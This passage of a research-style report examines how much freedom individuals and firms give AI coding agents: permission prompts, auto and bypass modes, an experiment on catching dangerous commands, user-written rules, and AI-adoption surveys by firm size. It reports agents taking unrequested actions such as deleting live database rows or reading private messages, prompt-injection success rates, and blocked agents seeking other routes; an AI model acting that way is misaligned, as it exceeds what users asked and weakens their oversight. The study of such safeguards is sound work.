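Suppose a fund has invested $10 million in a startup. If the startup limits its agents carefully and grows slowly, the fund's stake will be worth $20 million. If it gives its agents broad access in order to launch first, there is a 20% chance that the stake will be worth $200 million and an 80% chance that a data breach will destroy the company and cost its customers $50 million.

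The fast plan is worth an expected $40 million to the fund, twice as much as the careful plan, so the fund will prefer it. But customers can expect to lose $40 million under the fast plan, which cancels the gain. If the fund had to pay for that harm, it would choose the careful plan.

A fund can also bear this risk more easily than a founder can, because it spreads its money over many companies. Founders have only one company and may have spent years on it, so some will be more cautious than their investors. Investors also have more reason to be careful as a company grows, since a breach could cost a fund far more when its stake is worth $200 million than when it first invested.

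Venture capital gives some well-funded firms a motive to be careless, which is strongest when a company has raised money but has not yet built much to lose. But this motive applies to any risky way of growing fast, and an investor who wants rapid growth does not necessarily want the company to give its agents loose permissions.

### Mandates, targets and unreviewed code

In 2025, executives began to require their staff to use AI. In April, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published an internal memo that made AI use a basic expectation of every employee. Shopify would add questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews, and teams that wanted more staff first had to show why AI could not do the work.

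Other large companies applied similar pressure. In June Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, the head of Microsoft's developer division, had told managers that using AI was no longer optional and should count in staff assessments. Later that year Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be part of their reviews from 2026. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding tools, and fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

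These policies demand heavy use of AI, but heavy use does not require loose permissions. Lütke's memo pointed staff to tools Shopify had already set up. Coinbase's chief executive wanted AI to write more than half of the company's code, but said people had to review and understand the AI-written code and some parts of the business could not use it.

A mandate could still loosen permissions indirectly. An engineer who has to show more output has a reason to approve prompts without reading them, and a security team may find it harder to refuse an agent when the chief executive has told everyone to use one. The memos show that the pressure exists, but not that anyone responded to it this way.

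Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that Nick Durkin, the chief technology officer of Harness, said the engineering teams using AI most aggressively were having more failed deployments and security incidents. Harness sells software for managing such deployments, so it benefits from concern about their failures. Also, a team that releases twice as many changes will have more failures even if each change is as safe as before.

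Startups have gone furthest in handing coding over to AI. In March 2025 Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage startups, said that AI had written about 95% of the code at a quarter of the companies in its latest group. He added that their founders were technical and could have built the products themselves. The founders may still have read the code before release.

In February 2026 StrongDM, a venture-backed security company, described a small team whose rules barred humans from writing or reviewing code. The team replaced human review with automated tests. It wrote scenarios describing what the software should do and hid them from the coding agents, so that the agents could not write code just to pass them. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, which let it run many tests without touching real accounts.

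Dropping human review reduces StrongDM's control, but the company added other controls to compensate, so the rule alone does not make its delegation reckless. Whether it is reckless depends on whether the tests stop harmful changes before they reach customers. StrongDM's products control who can get into its customers' systems, so a flaw that the tests missed could expose many firms at once.

The companies that sell agents are racing too. After OpenClaw became popular, Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and Snowflake released or announced agent products for work within a few weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". Nvidia sells the chips that run AI, so it gains from wide adoption.

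However, several of these vendors competed on safety. Nvidia said its product would make OpenClaw more secure and reliable, and Perplexity presented its own agent as a more secure alternative. Buyers' concern about security can therefore give vendors a reason to add safeguards, at least visible ones. The same report describes accidents with agents at Amazon and Meta, so even companies with large engineering teams can fail to control agents.

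### Why competing firms still keep human review

Many software firms keep human review even when it slows them down. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports a study of more than 700 firms. Coding agents significantly increased how much code developers produced, but not how much software the firms shipped, and human review was the bottleneck. If competition had already forced firms to drop review, it would not be holding them back. But a firm might gain a lot by removing the bottleneck, so the temptation to do so will grow as agents write more code.

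Google is a useful case because it has vast resources and close rivals. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve the code.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved. It found no significant speedup in research as a whole.

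The 88% figure could reflect caution, if Google keeps people involved in work that agents could finish alone. It could equally reflect the limits of the models, if the agents get stuck or make poor choices without help. The figure does not show how many changes were released without human review, because steering or contributing to a change is different from approving its release. An engineer might help an agent write code that the agent can then release by itself, while another agent might write a change alone and still need an engineer's approval. The remaining 12% may therefore all have had a human reviewer.

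Other evidence suggests that the limits of the models explain at least part of it. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe leaving an agent unattended for 11 hours to look for ways to speed up Google's software for building agents, with nearly 17,000 automated tests available to check the code. One improvement cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%, but Google's engineers accepted only two of the agent's optimisations and rejected four.

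OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the performance of coding agents in AI research as uneven. Given that performance, even a firm that cares only about winning would keep its human reviewers, because they stop changes that its engineers do not want. Human review at the labs is therefore weak evidence of restraint for now, since it also serves their commercial interests.

Google's account of its own progress has also changed. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to build their successors were a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already controlled part of the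 computing resources used to develop the next models. Google is therefore giving agents access to resources as well as using them heavily, although it may limit how they use those resources.

Kavukcuoglu said that humans would keep oversight of the process. A better test of Google's caution will come when its reviewers find little left to reject. Human review will then slow the company down without obviously improving its products, and if its rivals have stopped doing it, Google will lose part of its lead by continuing.

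## The case that experience and product defaults matter more than size

Someone deciding whether to approve an agent's next command rarely works out the possible losses and gains, which the arguments from liability and competition use to predict how careful a principal will be. They may approve it out of habit, having approved hundreds like it, or the product's settings may let the agent act without asking. If habit and settings explain most of the differences between users, a hobbyist and a bank's engineer with the same product and experience should give their agents similar freedom.

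### What changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users approving each step beforehand, so that they rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong.

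This is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17% of cases, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It is also difficult to interrupt in time when a command can delete a database in seconds.

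The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so a new user who had never opened the settings looked cautious. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and to reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared, someone had to average about five a day. People who used it that heavily may have been willing to automate from the start, in which case the rise partly reflects who keeps using the product.

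In the same study, the very longest turns nearly doubled in length between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may have come from people returning from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. If so, the same people gave the agent more freedom at home than at work. But the number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain the fall equally well.

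Supervision also varied with the task. Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built on its models. Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical for any customer as the number of steps grows.

### Experts hand over more work at a time

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. An AI model rated the user's expertise in each session on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

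The agent took about five actions per prompt in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. Part of this gap comes from differences in the work. Among similar users doing similar tasks, each step up the expertise scale added about 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

Experts had good reason to delegate more. The study counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions were verified successes 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

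Expertise here means knowing the task, not being a programmer or working for a large organisation. In the study's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. A sole trader can therefore be an expert. But the same accountant may not know what the agent could do with the password to the accounts system, and the study did not measure this knowledge. The number of actions an agent takes is also a poor guide to danger, since reading 12 files takes 12 actions and deleting them all may take one.

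### How people respond to permission prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had reported 93% in March. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they do object when a question seems worth considering.

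Many users arrange for the agent to ask less often:

- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule by hand that lets the agent run certain shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. This was in June, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

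Some of the handwritten rules are extremely broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow a program such as Python that can run almost any code, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed the limit in practice. If they are percentages of those who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users did.

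The bypass figure counts sessions, which gives heavy users more weight. Those users also auto-approve most often, so fewer than 25% of users may rely on bypass mode. The figure also doesn't show how many of these sessions ran inside an isolated container.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Approval rates cannot show whether people would notice a dangerous command, so Anthropic tested this directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work in a special test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The study recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

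The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so they were a poor backup.

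Approval fatigue probably explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

The test may overstate how careless people are in their own work, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and some may have wanted to finish quickly. It may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier version of the classifier did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of them.

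A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which is low enough for people to leave it switched on.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by having an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better habits. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and harm is probably much rarer in ordinary ones.

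### Why fewer approvals need not mean less care

Suppose three developers each run an agent that attempts 100 dangerous commands. The first approves prompts as the paid testers did, the second uses auto mode, and the third uses bypass mode with no other protection. At the rates in the experiment, about 86 commands run on the first developer's computer, 11 on the second's and all 100 on the third's. The first developer answers by far the most prompts, but the number of dangerous commands that run is much closer to the third's than to the second's.

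Counting the people who have turned off approval prompts would therefore miss those who click "approve" without reading.

A developer who reads every command carefully might still do better than the classifier. Anthropic accepted in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for such developers, and it continues to recommend that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But few people can stay that attentive over dozens of prompts a day.

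The risk of a permissive setting also depends on the product. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. With each product in its least restricted mode, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's then-latest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and both companies have since released newer models. But if the difference was close to that large, two equally careless users could have faced very different risks because they chose different vendors.

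### Which customers got auto mode first

Claude Code originally started in Manual mode for everyone. On 24 March, Anthropic launched auto mode as an optional preview for Team plan customers, with large organisations on the Enterprise plan due to follow within days, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). All users could choose it by July.

The change of default took longer to reach large customers:

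| Date in 2026 | Individual and Team plans | Enterprise plan and cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 August | Manual mode by default | Manual mode by default |
| From 14 August | Auto mode by default | Manual mode, unless an administrator or user chose auto mode |
| By 28 September | Auto mode by default | Auto mode by default from version 2.1.283 |

Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported the August change on the day it took effect, and Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) described the later version in September. Anthropic had kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it.

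For up to six weeks, then, the vendor's defaults gave different safeguards to a freelancer and an engineer at a large company who had never changed their settings. The engineer's agent asked permission, while the freelancer's mostly did not. Because the vendor chose both defaults, the difference doesn't show that the large company was more careful. If the paid testers were typical, the freelancer was also safer than the engineer.

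Auto mode is now the default for new interactive sessions on every plan and cloud provider, with a few exceptions. According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions start in Manual mode at organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps, again starting with individual and Team plans.

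Defaults mostly affect people who never change them. Even when Manual was the default for everyone, a quarter of sessions started in bypass mode. Users who had already made bypass mode their default keep it, although those on individual and Team plans get a one-time offer to switch. A safer default will do little for these users unless they accept the offer.

The software can still limit the ways people enter a risky mode. Claude Code ignores an instruction to start in bypass mode if the instruction comes from a project's own settings file. Otherwise, someone could download a stranger's project and lose their protections without noticing.

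Size still matters here, because large organisations have administrators who can set the default for everyone. The American company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Since mid-May, auto mode's classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Vorwerck (2026) notes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once.

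Anthropic chose these companies as success stories, so they may not be typical. But Gusto's experience shows that staff at an established company can drift towards bypass mode just as hobbyists can. The company could respond by changing a setting for everyone, whereas a hobbyist has to make that change alone or wait for the vendor to do it.

### What developers say about their decisions

Usage data shows what people clicked but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who develop software with AI agents and then surveyed 115 others.

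Most respondents considered how much an action could affect. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81% were more willing to grant access with clear limits. Over three quarters checked more carefully when a request would let the agent change or delete something or gain extra privileges. More than half said they would never grant administrator rights.

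A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 57% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after repeated, similar requests. These findings fit Anthropic's figures on experience, although Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust.

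Deadlines could override other concerns. One interviewee, a senior developer at a company with more than 500 staff, said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, check that the result worked and release it. They had used AI assistants for less than six months, so long habit was probably not the cause. Another senior developer at a large company sometimes just hoped the agent did the right thing.

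The only interviewee from a company with 50 or fewer staff was one of the more careful. This person read and approved the requests one by one, which they found exhausting, and relied on backups in case something went wrong. One person cannot represent all small companies, and 13 of the 18 interviewees worked for large ones. But the interviews show that working for a large employer doesn't prevent careless approval.

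The work environment made some people more careful and others less so. Nearly a third of respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects, which supports the idea that people take more care when they have more to lose. But 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees trusted agents more because their employer provided safeguards. A large company's protections may therefore make its staff less watchful, which is reasonable if the protections work but dangerous if staff overestimate them.

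These findings are all self-reported, and people may judge themselves too generously. In the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. The paid testers were a different group, but so few of them noticed a dangerous command that there is reason to be somewhat sceptical of such answers.

### Rules that users write for themselves

If repeated prompts wear people down, one possible remedy is to let them set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

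One group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

People who used their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those with the AI model. The first difference was statistically significant, but the second was not once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

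Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had the user's explicit approval. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

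The AI model had the same weakness. It correctly passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, who approved nearly half. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier instead blocks the action, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. The software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

People who decided on every action in Yan's experiment did much better than Anthropic's paid testers, who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, written as code, among many routine ones. The two studies used different tasks and people, but the contrast suggests that users' attention depends heavily on how a product presents its prompts.

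Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were mild. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. So the experiment is better evidence about how rules work than about how reckless ordinary people are.

### Why these figures cannot rule out an effect of size

None of the published figures compare small users with large ones, or rich users with poor ones. Anthropic breaks its data down by experience, expertise and permission mode, but not by the customer's size or wealth. Salerno and colleagues did not ask survey respondents how large their organisation was, and Yan did not compare participants by income. Experience may well matter, but these studies cannot show that it matters more than size.

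Experience could create a difference between large and small users even if size itself had no effect. Suppose new users approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions and experienced users do so in 40%, whoever they work for. If experienced users account for 70% of sessions at large companies but only 20% among hobbyists, large companies will approve everything automatically in 34% of sessions and hobbyists in 24%. The companies would look more careless, although employees and hobbyists with the same experience behaved identically. With these rates, experience alone could not make one group approve everything more than twice as often as the other, so a larger gap would need another explanation.

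Most of the evidence also comes from a single vendor, Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. In August it reported that teams and enterprises using auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, so it benefits commercially if customers believe that agents can safely work with less supervision. This interest is no reason to dismiss the experiment, whose design and counts are public, but an independent team could repeat it with developers working on their own code.

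Anthropic could also publish the share of sessions in bypass mode for each type of plan. Plans are only a rough guide to size, since a freelancer with wide access may have the same subscription as a student. But the comparison would show whether people who pay for themselves supervise their agents less than people whose employer pays.

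## Which individuals and firms use agents most

How much reckless delegation comes from principals of each size depends partly on what share of them use agents. Official statistics in the United States and Europe show that large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. However, most of these surveys cover AI in general, including chatbots and image generators, so they give only indirect evidence about agents.

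### What the official surveys ask

The most detailed figures by size come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every 12 weeks. The programmer Simon Willison traced how the AI question has changed. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the Bureau has asked whether, in the last two weeks, the business used:

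- AI "in producing goods or services", until November 2025
- AI "in any of its business functions", from 17 November 2025
- "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, from 19 October 2026, because of an executive order.

The second wording includes uses such as drafting emails and immediately raised the measured rate, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. The latest figures by firm size predate the third wording.

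The first two versions list "virtual agents" as an example of AI. Many businesses use that term for a chatbot that only answers customers' questions. A firm that answers yes may therefore have an agent with access to its accounts, a chatbot on its website or an employee who uses AI to write advertisements.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, covers only enterprises with at least ten employees. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) includes smaller businesses in its fortnightly survey. The ONS gives firms a list of AI technologies, such as large language models and image processing, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses at least one. The survey leaves out finance and insurance, and its headline figure does not separate light use from AI built into production.

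### Adoption by firm size

AI use by US businesses has grown quickly under either wording of the survey question. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. Under the broader wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

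Willison used the Bureau's October release to chart adoption in seven size classes. Each figure is an average of six successive surveys:

| Number of employees | Share of US businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI adoption hardly changes with size among firms with fewer than 50 employees, but rises steeply with size above that. The largest firms have recently widened their lead, with the share using AI rising from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% by October.

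The share of European Union enterprises using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). Among large enterprises, the share rose from 41.2% (Inzonex, *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*) to about 55%. Among small enterprises, it was 17% (The Next Web, *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*).

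Large European firms' lead over the average enterprise in AI use grew from about 28 percentage points to 35, but it shrank in relative terms, from 3.1 times the average rate to 2.8 times.

National figures follow the same pattern. In Ireland, 17.2% of small enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 28.6% of medium ones and 57.7% of large ones, according to the Central Statistics Office. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that in Germany, AI use ranged from 23% of enterprises with 10 to 49 employees to 57% of those in the largest size group.

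In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that AI use among businesses with ten or more employees rose from around 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. A separate government telephone survey found faster growth. *AI Adoption Research*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported that 16% of businesses used AI in early 2025. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reported that a second round of interviews, from January to April 2026, found AI in use at 32% of businesses overall and 52% of larger firms.

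The table compares the surveys that give figures for both ends of the size range:

| Survey | Date | Smallest class | Largest class | Large ÷ small | Separate question on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, charted by Willison | October 2026 | 23.3% (1–4 employees) | 40.7% (250 or more) | 1.7 | No |
| Eurostat, reported by The Next Web | 2025 | 17% (small) | 55% (large) | 3.2 | No |
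| CSO, Ireland | 2025 | 17.2% (small) | 57.7% (large) | 3.4 | No |
| ONS, UK | June 2026 | 28% (0–9 employees) | 49% (250 or more) | 1.8 | No |
| DSIT, UK | February to May 2025 | 14% (micro, 5–9 employees) | 36% (large) | 2.6 | Yes |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, because the surveys define AI and the size classes differently. But large firms lead in every survey, by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.4.

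AI use varies at least as much by industry as by size. In the ONS survey, 58% of businesses in information and communication used AI, compared with 13% in construction. That gap of 45 percentage points is more than twice the 21-point gap between the largest and smallest businesses. Size and industry also reinforce each other. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, compared with 18% of all firms.

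### Very small firms

American firms with one to four employees are slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to 19. Willison's chart does not show the margin of error for this difference, but Allen (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, found something similar in earlier data. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen reported that the smallest firms adopted AI more than their size alone would predict. In a separate survey of executives, firms in every size class except the largest used large language models at similar rates.

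This matters for the count of small principals, because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees.

One likely reason is that small firms are more likely to be young, and Allen cites research that younger firms are active AI users. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, also found higher use at younger firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. New firms have no old software to replace, and a three-person business adopts AI as soon as its owner starts using it.

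AI use did not grow steadily among the smallest firms, however. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in use between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, while larger firms increased their use. In May, fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI. The October average of 23.3% suggests that they began to catch up over the summer.

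European surveys could easily miss this pattern. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, DSIT left out those with fewer than five, and the ONS groups sole traders with firms of up to nine. The American figures cover only businesses with employees, so they exclude freelancers who work alone.

Estimates for small firms also vary with who runs the survey. Ingham mentions a Simply Business survey in which 47% of British small businesses used AI, while the ONS found 28% among firms with up to nine employees.

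DSIT interviewed 100 businesses and found that micro and small firms commonly adopted AI by trial and error, while medium-sized and large firms more often calculated the return on investment first. One micro business in information and communication called its approach "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary", and said this was because it was small. This fits the idea that small users have fewer checks on delegation, but a firm can calculate the financial return on an agent without checking what the agent is permitted to do.

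### How much firms use AI once they have it

Most firms that have adopted AI still use it lightly. Only 10% of AI-using businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that they used it extensively. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Ingham reports that only 14% of businesses in the 2026 British government survey considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

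Small adopters use AI more intensively than large ones by some measures. In the ONS survey, 17% of AI-using firms with up to nine employees used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates gives extensive users as a share of all firms:

- Up to nine employees: 28% × 17% = 4.8%
- 250 or more employees: 49% × 9% = 4.4%

By this measure, the lead of large firms disappears. The result is tentative, because the question was new and large firms were much more likely to say they were unsure. Firms of different sizes may also interpret "extensive" differently. A three-person firm might call its use extensive if two people use a chatbot all day, while a bank with hundreds of such people might not.

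DSIT found a similar pattern in the share of staff who used AI. Among businesses that had adopted AI, that share averaged 38% in micro firms, 26% in small firms, 18% in medium-sized firms and 20% in large firms.

Large firms seem to use AI for a wider range of work. DSIT found that among businesses that used AI or planned to, 75% of large ones used or intended to use it for automation, compared with 47% overall. Micro firms favoured creative work and content. Agents' work is more like automation than like writing advertisements, so large firms might adopt agents sooner even if fewer of their staff use AI.

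### What the surveys show about agents

For DSIT's 2025 survey, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses and asked the person responsible for technology whether the business was using each of several AI technologies, including agentic AI. Pilots counted as use. Among businesses that used AI, 7% said they used agentic AI, the lowest figure for any named technology. Since 16% of businesses used AI, that is about 1% of all businesses.

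DSIT asked follow-up questions to the 59 businesses that reported using agents, and 78% said they had the technology in live use, while 16% were still piloting it. These figures do not show how widely each business used agents, since a business with one working agent in one department would count as a live user.

Some respondents may not have understood the question. Very few of the businesses DSIT interviewed in depth could explain how agentic AI worked. In the survey, 13% of agent users said they had used it for more than two years, which would mean they started before the spring of 2023, when few such products existed. Agentic AI was also most common in the industry group covering farming, mining, manufacturing and energy. Some respondents may have been thinking of older kinds of industrial automation.

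DSIT highlighted differences in agent use between industries but none between firms of different sizes. With 59 users in the sample, the survey could have detected only a very large difference. It also dates from early 2025, and agents have become far more capable and popular since then.

In 2025, 6.2% of Irish enterprises used AI to automate workflows or assist in decisions, according to the CSO. This comes close to measuring the use of agents, but it includes software that only recommends a decision for a person to make. The ONS is considering how to measure "agentic workflows" in future.

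Until such figures exist, the general surveys can still narrow down the possibilities. A firm's agent adoption rate is its AI adoption rate multiplied by the share of AI users that have agents:

*a* (agents) = *a* (AI) × share of AI users that use agents

In the ONS survey, the largest firms were 1.75 times as likely as the smallest to use AI. Among firms that used AI, the smallest were 1.9 times as likely as the largest to use it extensively, while large firms were more likely to use it for automation. If agent use tracked extensive use, the largest and smallest firms would be about equally likely to use agents. If it tracked automation, the gap in agent use would be wider than the gap in AI use. Automation seems the better guide, because a firm can use a chatbot extensively without an agent. Large firms are therefore probably more likely to use agents, but the evidence is indirect.

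### Individuals, and staff who adopt AI on their own

Individuals use AI more than the business figures suggest. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, and about half the population used it outside work. Only 12% had used it at work every day in the previous week. In Britain, 55% of people in work told the ONS in mid-2026 that they used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses with ten or more employees.

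If half the population uses AI at home, a great many hobbyists could delegate tasks to agents. But asking a chatbot for a recipe isn't delegation, and these surveys do not measure how many home users have connected an agent to their email or files.

The figures for workers also cast doubt on what large firms report. If each employee at a firm of 250 had an independent 2% chance of using AI, the chance that nobody there used it would be 0.98²⁵⁰, or less than 1%. Yet about 59% of American firms of at least that size did not report using AI in October. Many respondents probably counted only tools the firm had adopted, and some may not have known whether their colleagues used AI. About 10% to 11% of businesses answered "do not know" to the Bureau's AI question in late 2025.

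The working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. It also found that staff sometimes used AI that their firm had not formally adopted. Business surveys can therefore miss agents that employees connect to work accounts without approval, such as the OpenClaw installations that Bitdefender found on corporate machines. The surveys may understate agent use most at large firms, which have more staff who might do this.

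Allen doubts that unapproved use is still a major reason why surveys disagree. Senior executives report very high rates of AI adoption when they answer for the whole firm. In a November 2025 survey, firms that had adopted AI employed about 78% of the American workforce. Yotzov and colleagues put adoption at 69% of firms across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives in both surveys may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

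Payment records also give a higher figure than the Census Bureau's. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. A business counts even if it pays for only one subscription, and businesses in the payment data may not be typical.

### Most adopters are small, but most of their staff are not

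The 78% figure is so much higher than the Census Bureau's 18% for the end of 2025 partly because it gives more weight to large employers. In the figures Allen cites, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but employ only about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

Combining these shares with the October adoption rates gives a rough picture of who the adopters are:

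| Firm size | Share of AI-using firms | Share of people employed at AI-using firms |
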